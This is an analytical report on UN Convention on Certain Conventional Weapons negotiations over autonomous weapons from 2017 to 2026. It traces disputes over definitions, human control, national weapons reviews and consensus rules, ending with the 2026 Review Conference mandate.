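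By the annual meeting it was clear that the four weeks would not happen. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2017), delivered on 23 November, Wareham welcomed the consensus on continuing the talks but regretted their lack of ambition. She argued that developing "options" was not enough when the options were already clear. She asked the parties to split the ten days into at least two meetings and hold one early in the year. She also wanted fewer panels of outside experts and more discussion between governments, and asked governments to say where they drew the line on autonomy. The campaign still wanted a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018 and a ban protocol by the end of 2019.

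In its review of the year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called 2017 "effectively a 'lost year'" for diplomacy. The formal group had raised expectations of more substantive talks, but it had met once, and the parties had then only renewed its mandate. This is a fair verdict on progress towards a treaty, but it reflects less of the year's political gains, which the review also reported, such as the NAM's new position and the three new supporters of a ban.

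The timetable required a consensus for negotiations within a year, but Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed a ban. The Campaign suggested that states look for other mechanisms if the CCW failed to produce results quickly. China had already objected on 15 November that a treaty made outside the CCW without the "major players" would be meaningless. Governments had previously made treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but such treaties bind only the states that join them.

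In an editorial of 20 November, in the last issue of the *CCW Report*, Acheson compared the opponents' arguments with those nuclear-armed states use to defend their arsenals. Acheson argued that in both cases, governments that have or are developing the weapons tell others that they do not understand the subject, that the feared use will never happen and that the weapons bring humanitarian and military benefits. Acheson named France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and noted that nuclear-armed Pakistan supported a ban.

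The comparison is a reason to be wary of assurances from governments with an interest in the weapons, but it does not show that their arguments are wrong. Australia, Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons, made some of the same points, and France proposed a declaration that the United States and Russia rejected.

### Article 36, the Red Cross and Gill's reply

At the annual meeting on 22 November, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the many states willing to adopt a legally binding ban on weapons without meaningful human control, and proposed that the next talks examine what that control requires. Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to rely on national weapons reviews. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the expert group, treated stronger reviews as one way to implement future rules.

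The ICRC was more cautious about the form of those rules and had not called for a ban. But its lawyer Kathleen Lawand told the news agency AFP that limits were "urgently needed" because the technology was moving fast, and that states now had to decide what effective human control meant in practice.

Gill defended the slower pace to reporters on 17 November. "The robots are not taking over the world," he said, according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). He said humans were still in charge and people should be careful not to dramatise the issue. He was very happy with the group's start and thought it would be unwise to rush. A ban, or even agreement on rules, was still a long way off. The next step was to discuss how the weapons worked and how states should control their use.

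Gill's case was strongest as a description of what the CCW could do. If he had pressed for a treaty that week, several governments whose consent he needed would have objected. Wareham answered that countries did not have time "to waste just talking about this subject" while armed forces and companies were investing large sums in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Gill's approach kept every government in the talks but gave those that wanted no result little reason to change their position.

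## The main disagreements and what later years showed

The dispute over a treaty rested on narrower disagreements about definitions, human control, existing law and how the CCW worked. The expert group argued about all of them for almost nine more years. In September 2026 it adopted a report that settled some points, and in November the Seventh Review Conference again put off the question of a treaty.

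### Whether a definition had to come first

Take a warship's missile defence that the crew has switched to automatic. Its radar follows incoming objects, its computer compares their speed and course with stored limits, and its gun fires unless an officer stops it. Navies have had such systems for decades. The descriptions that Acheson recorded in November 2017 give different answers about whether this is an autonomous weapon, and the expert group's description of 2026 adds another:

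| Who described it | What makes a weapon autonomous | The missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2017 | It can "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force without human intervention" | Probably covered, unless firing only at missiles does not count as lethal force |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | It understands a high level of intent and works out its own course of action, with little need for human oversight | Not covered, because it follows fixed rules |
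| France, 2017 | It belongs to the future and has no human supervision once activated | Not covered, because it is in service and an officer supervises it |
| ICRC, 2017 | It has autonomy in critical functions such as targeting | Covered |
| Expert group, 2026 | It can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and can kill | Probably covered if it can also hit crewed aircraft |

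A government that adopts the British description can easily accept strict rules, because the rules would probably not cover anything it owns. Under the Norwegian description, it might have to defend or modify equipment already in use. Brigadier Patrick Bezombes, a French panellist, defined fully autonomous weapons even more narrowly, as weapons outside the military hierarchy that are impossible to control or deactivate. He wanted the group to discuss only future technologies of that kind. Few armies would want such a machine, so a ban on it would change little.

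Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to leaving out present-day technology. Switzerland thought a narrower definition might be necessary for regulation but not for discussion at that stage. Brazil and Ireland also disliked the word "lethal", since international humanitarian law protects civilian buildings as well as people. Sweden warned that a technical definition would be difficult because the same technology has civilian uses.

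Russia wanted definitions settled first, partly because there was no agreed text. According to Acheson's account of 14 November, it also argued that any criteria for autonomy or human control might apply equally to cyber weapons or human enhancement, and asked why supporters of a ban were being "selective". Egypt replied by citing the precedent of the blinding-laser ban, which states had begun work on without a prior definition.

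From 2024, the group worked roughly as Egypt had suggested, discussing the description of the weapons and the possible rules together in a single draft that its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the draft's description "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. The adopted version leaves out weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the Review Conference. Nobody on the warship makes that choice for each incoming object.

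States still disagreed about a treaty after agreeing on a description. A week after the group adopted its report, Russia said at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial, automatic transcript. The lack of a definition had been a real difficulty in 2017, but it was clearly not the only one for Russia.

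### What a human has to control

Every state in the 2017 discussion accepted that humans needed some control over weapons and the use of force. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over use of force". Designers would have to build each weapon so that commanders and operators could exercise that judgment, but no fixed minimum would apply to every weapon. The American delegation argued that this wording kept attention on human beings, to whom the law applies.

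Such flexibility has a good practical reason, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a commander planning to bomb a building may have days. But the phrase sets no minimum level of judgment, so a government could call almost any arrangement appropriate.

The Netherlands insisted on meaningful human control over targeting but accepted that humans could exercise it in what it called the "wider loop". For example, a commander might send a loitering munition to destroy radar vehicles in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander chooses the type of target, the place and the time in the wider loop. In the inner loop, the software matches a particular vehicle to its target profile and triggers the attack. The Dutch delegation said that as long as humans kept control in the wider loop, the weapons would raise no additional ethical issues and states would not need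 to ban them.

Brazil replied that the wider loop was useful for working out who was responsible but not for determining which weapons were compatible with IHL. It said this required human control in the inner loop. The objection is strongest when circumstances change after launch. If a school bus stops beside the radar vehicle, the commander could not have taken it into account when making the earlier decision. But requiring human control in the inner loop would rule out some defensive weapons that work only because they fire faster than a person can react.

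Other statements did not make clear whether a human had to approve each target or only the whole mission. The United Kingdom said that a decision to strike always required human authority, and France said that humans must be able to take the final decision on lethal force. Cuba was more specific and wanted human control over target selection. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC said that international humanitarian law required a direct link between a human operator's intention and the outcome of an attack, which might call for constant supervision and a communication link for cancelling the mission.

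By September 2025, delegations were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The phrase combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", which many other states preferred, and "context-appropriate" kept the flexibility that the United States had wanted.

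The report of September 2026 is more concrete. In the summary by 日本時事新聞, it lists measures that would help states comply with IHL:

- people use the weapons within a responsible human chain of command and control;
- they limit the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- they can stop or disable the weapon where feasible;
- states guard against biased data and AI models, and against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

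Most of these measures concern the wider loop. This is almost unavoidable under the new description of autonomous weapons, which excludes any weapon whose user chooses the specific target and moment. Brazil's inner loop therefore came to define which weapons the rules cover, while the rules themselves are closer to the Dutch position. Russia still maintained at the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control.

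### Existing law and national weapons reviews

France argued on 14 November 2017 that IHL was sufficient for autonomous weapons. Russia said the problem was poor compliance with IHL, which new rules would not fix. Those who considered IHL sufficient relied on weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Lieutenant Colonel Brown, the British panellist, said reviews would prevent states from producing weapons that were not precise, discriminate and proportionate.

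Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to improve the reviews. The Netherlands proposed an interpretative guide to best practice, and both countries, along with France, Germany and Japan, supported reviews and greater openness about them. Switzerland also pointed out that an autonomous weapon connected to a state's existing network may act on data from sensors or software that nobody had reviewed because they were not weapons themselves. A review of the weapon alone can miss this problem, so reviewers would have to examine those systems too.

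Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan said that autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur, gave one reason on the law and ethics panel. The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and Lambert argued that this takes interpretation and values as well as a procedure. A machine that cannot make such a judgment would be dangerous in a city, but its use could still be lawful in a missile defence system on the open sea, where there may be no civilians nearby. The argument therefore supports limits on the weapons' locations and targets better than it supports the claim that none could ever comply.

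Doubts about machine learning are harder for supporters of reviews to answer. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, asked how reviewers could assess bias in training data and how a system that continued to learn after its review would keep to the law. A review covers a weapon only in the state that reviewers examined, so it no longer applies if the software later changes its own behaviour. An army could freeze the software before deployment or repeat the review after every significant change, but a repeat review would require tests that show how the new version behaves. David Shim, a South Korean robotics researcher, told the military panel that such systems needed a new kind of testing, with rigorous trials of every scenario that people could imagine, although these trials would still leave out scenarios that nobody had imagined.

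Lawand was concerned that, because each state conducts its own reviews, two governments could examine similar weapons and reach opposite conclusions, and the less cautious one could develop them with few limits. She wanted states to share experience and set common standards, for example on predictability. Russia feared that a special approach to one type of weapon could "shatter" the universality of reviews. Brazil supported more standard reviews but said they could not replace an international agreement.

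The later talks did not resolve this dispute. The draft report of July 2026 contained several prohibitions that the ICRC wanted to keep. The ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Austria told the preparatory meeting that in the final week a few delegations brought last-minute changes and important paragraphs disappeared. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC judged that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was not in the final text.

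The United States maintained in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Recent wars offer only indirect evidence on the second claim. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, but also notes that humans still controlled such weapons, though very remotely. The figure shows how much harm cheap drones can do, but not whether autonomy would increase or reduce that harm. Russia could read it as support for its old argument about compliance.

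### Consensus and ten days a year

Governments had accepted in 2017 that the group would work by consensus, and most of them had accepted ten days for 2018. Defenders of the arrangement wanted the main military powers in the room. Its critics expected those same powers to block any result. The main changes in the group's task show how slowly it moved:

| Decision | Task | Formal meeting days |
|---|---|---|
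| December 2016 | "Explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" | 10 in 2017, of which it used 5 |
| November 2017 | Continue that work | 10 in 2018 |
| November 2018 | Continue that work | 7 in 2019 |
| December 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 10 in 2022 |
| November 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 10 a year, 2024–2026 |
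| November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 10 a year, with a report in 2028 |

Only the group's 2018 work followed directly from the 2017 renewal. The group met for ten days that year and drew up ten possible guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2019, with less time, it added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the annual meeting endorsed the list. These principles developed points in the November 2017 conclusions, including the area of work on human-machine interaction that China had tried to delete.

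The group's work after 2019 needed new decisions, which any party could have blocked. The December 2021 mandate, reproduced in the group's 2022 report (United Nations, 2022), and the 2023 mandate, in the United Nations final report on the 2025 meeting, both trace the group to Decision 1 of 2016. The 2017 renewal kept the group in existence but did not oblige anyone to move on to an instrument. In 2017 the group was to discuss options "without prejudging policy outcomes", and in 2023 the parties used similar wording when they asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

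The group's 2023 mandate was its first to last three years, as In den Bosch pointed out in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to separate consultations under the UN General Assembly. The parties had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. It needed until September 2026, but support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, over 70 were ready, including 66 CCW parties, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself.

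The parties had shortened the 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and did little more than approve ten more days for the group and set the date of the Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The group's last session ended on 4 September 2026. That day Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported doubts that the countries would agree, but they adopted the report by consensus. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result" and said no delegation had got its preferred outcome. Austria welcomed the common ground but said "another deliberative mandate" would not solve the remaining issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions.

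Three proposals for the next mandate were on the table at the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November:

- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could update such a document easily and apply it without waiting for ratification.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting.
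- A proposal in a conference document provided for a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year.

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states. Russia had objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties worked without ever adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. A similar objection in 2017 had kept only one item off the agenda.

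*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final night. Løvold supports a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. By Friday afternoon the draft on screen in the closed meeting proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". During the night this became a "protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The final document does not name the states that objected, so the public cannot check the details against an official record.

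The parties endorsed the group's elements and asked it to turn them into an instrument by 2028. The group will also recommend whether the parties should adopt that instrument as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements, but it leaves the oldest dispute unresolved. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

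More meeting days might have helped with technical detail, since the group produced a far more substantial text in its 30 days between 2024 and 2026 than in its five days in 2017. But the governments behind the changes in the final week and on the final night knew the subject well and did not want binding rules, so extra time would probably not have changed their position.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so it is the obvious alternative to the CCW. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a draft resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Through the resolution, the majority urged the CCW's parties to move to negotiations but did not open a rival forum. All the opponents except North Korea belong to the CCW, where any one of them can block a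 decision.

Defenders of consensus usually argue that a treaty without the major military powers would leave those powers' weapons unregulated. Consensus does not fully solve that problem, because even a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could allow its adoption and then not join. Russia and the United States have instead resisted a mandate to negotiate one, perhaps because a treaty can put political pressure even on states that do not join it. Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The CCW expert group next meets on 1–5 March 2027.
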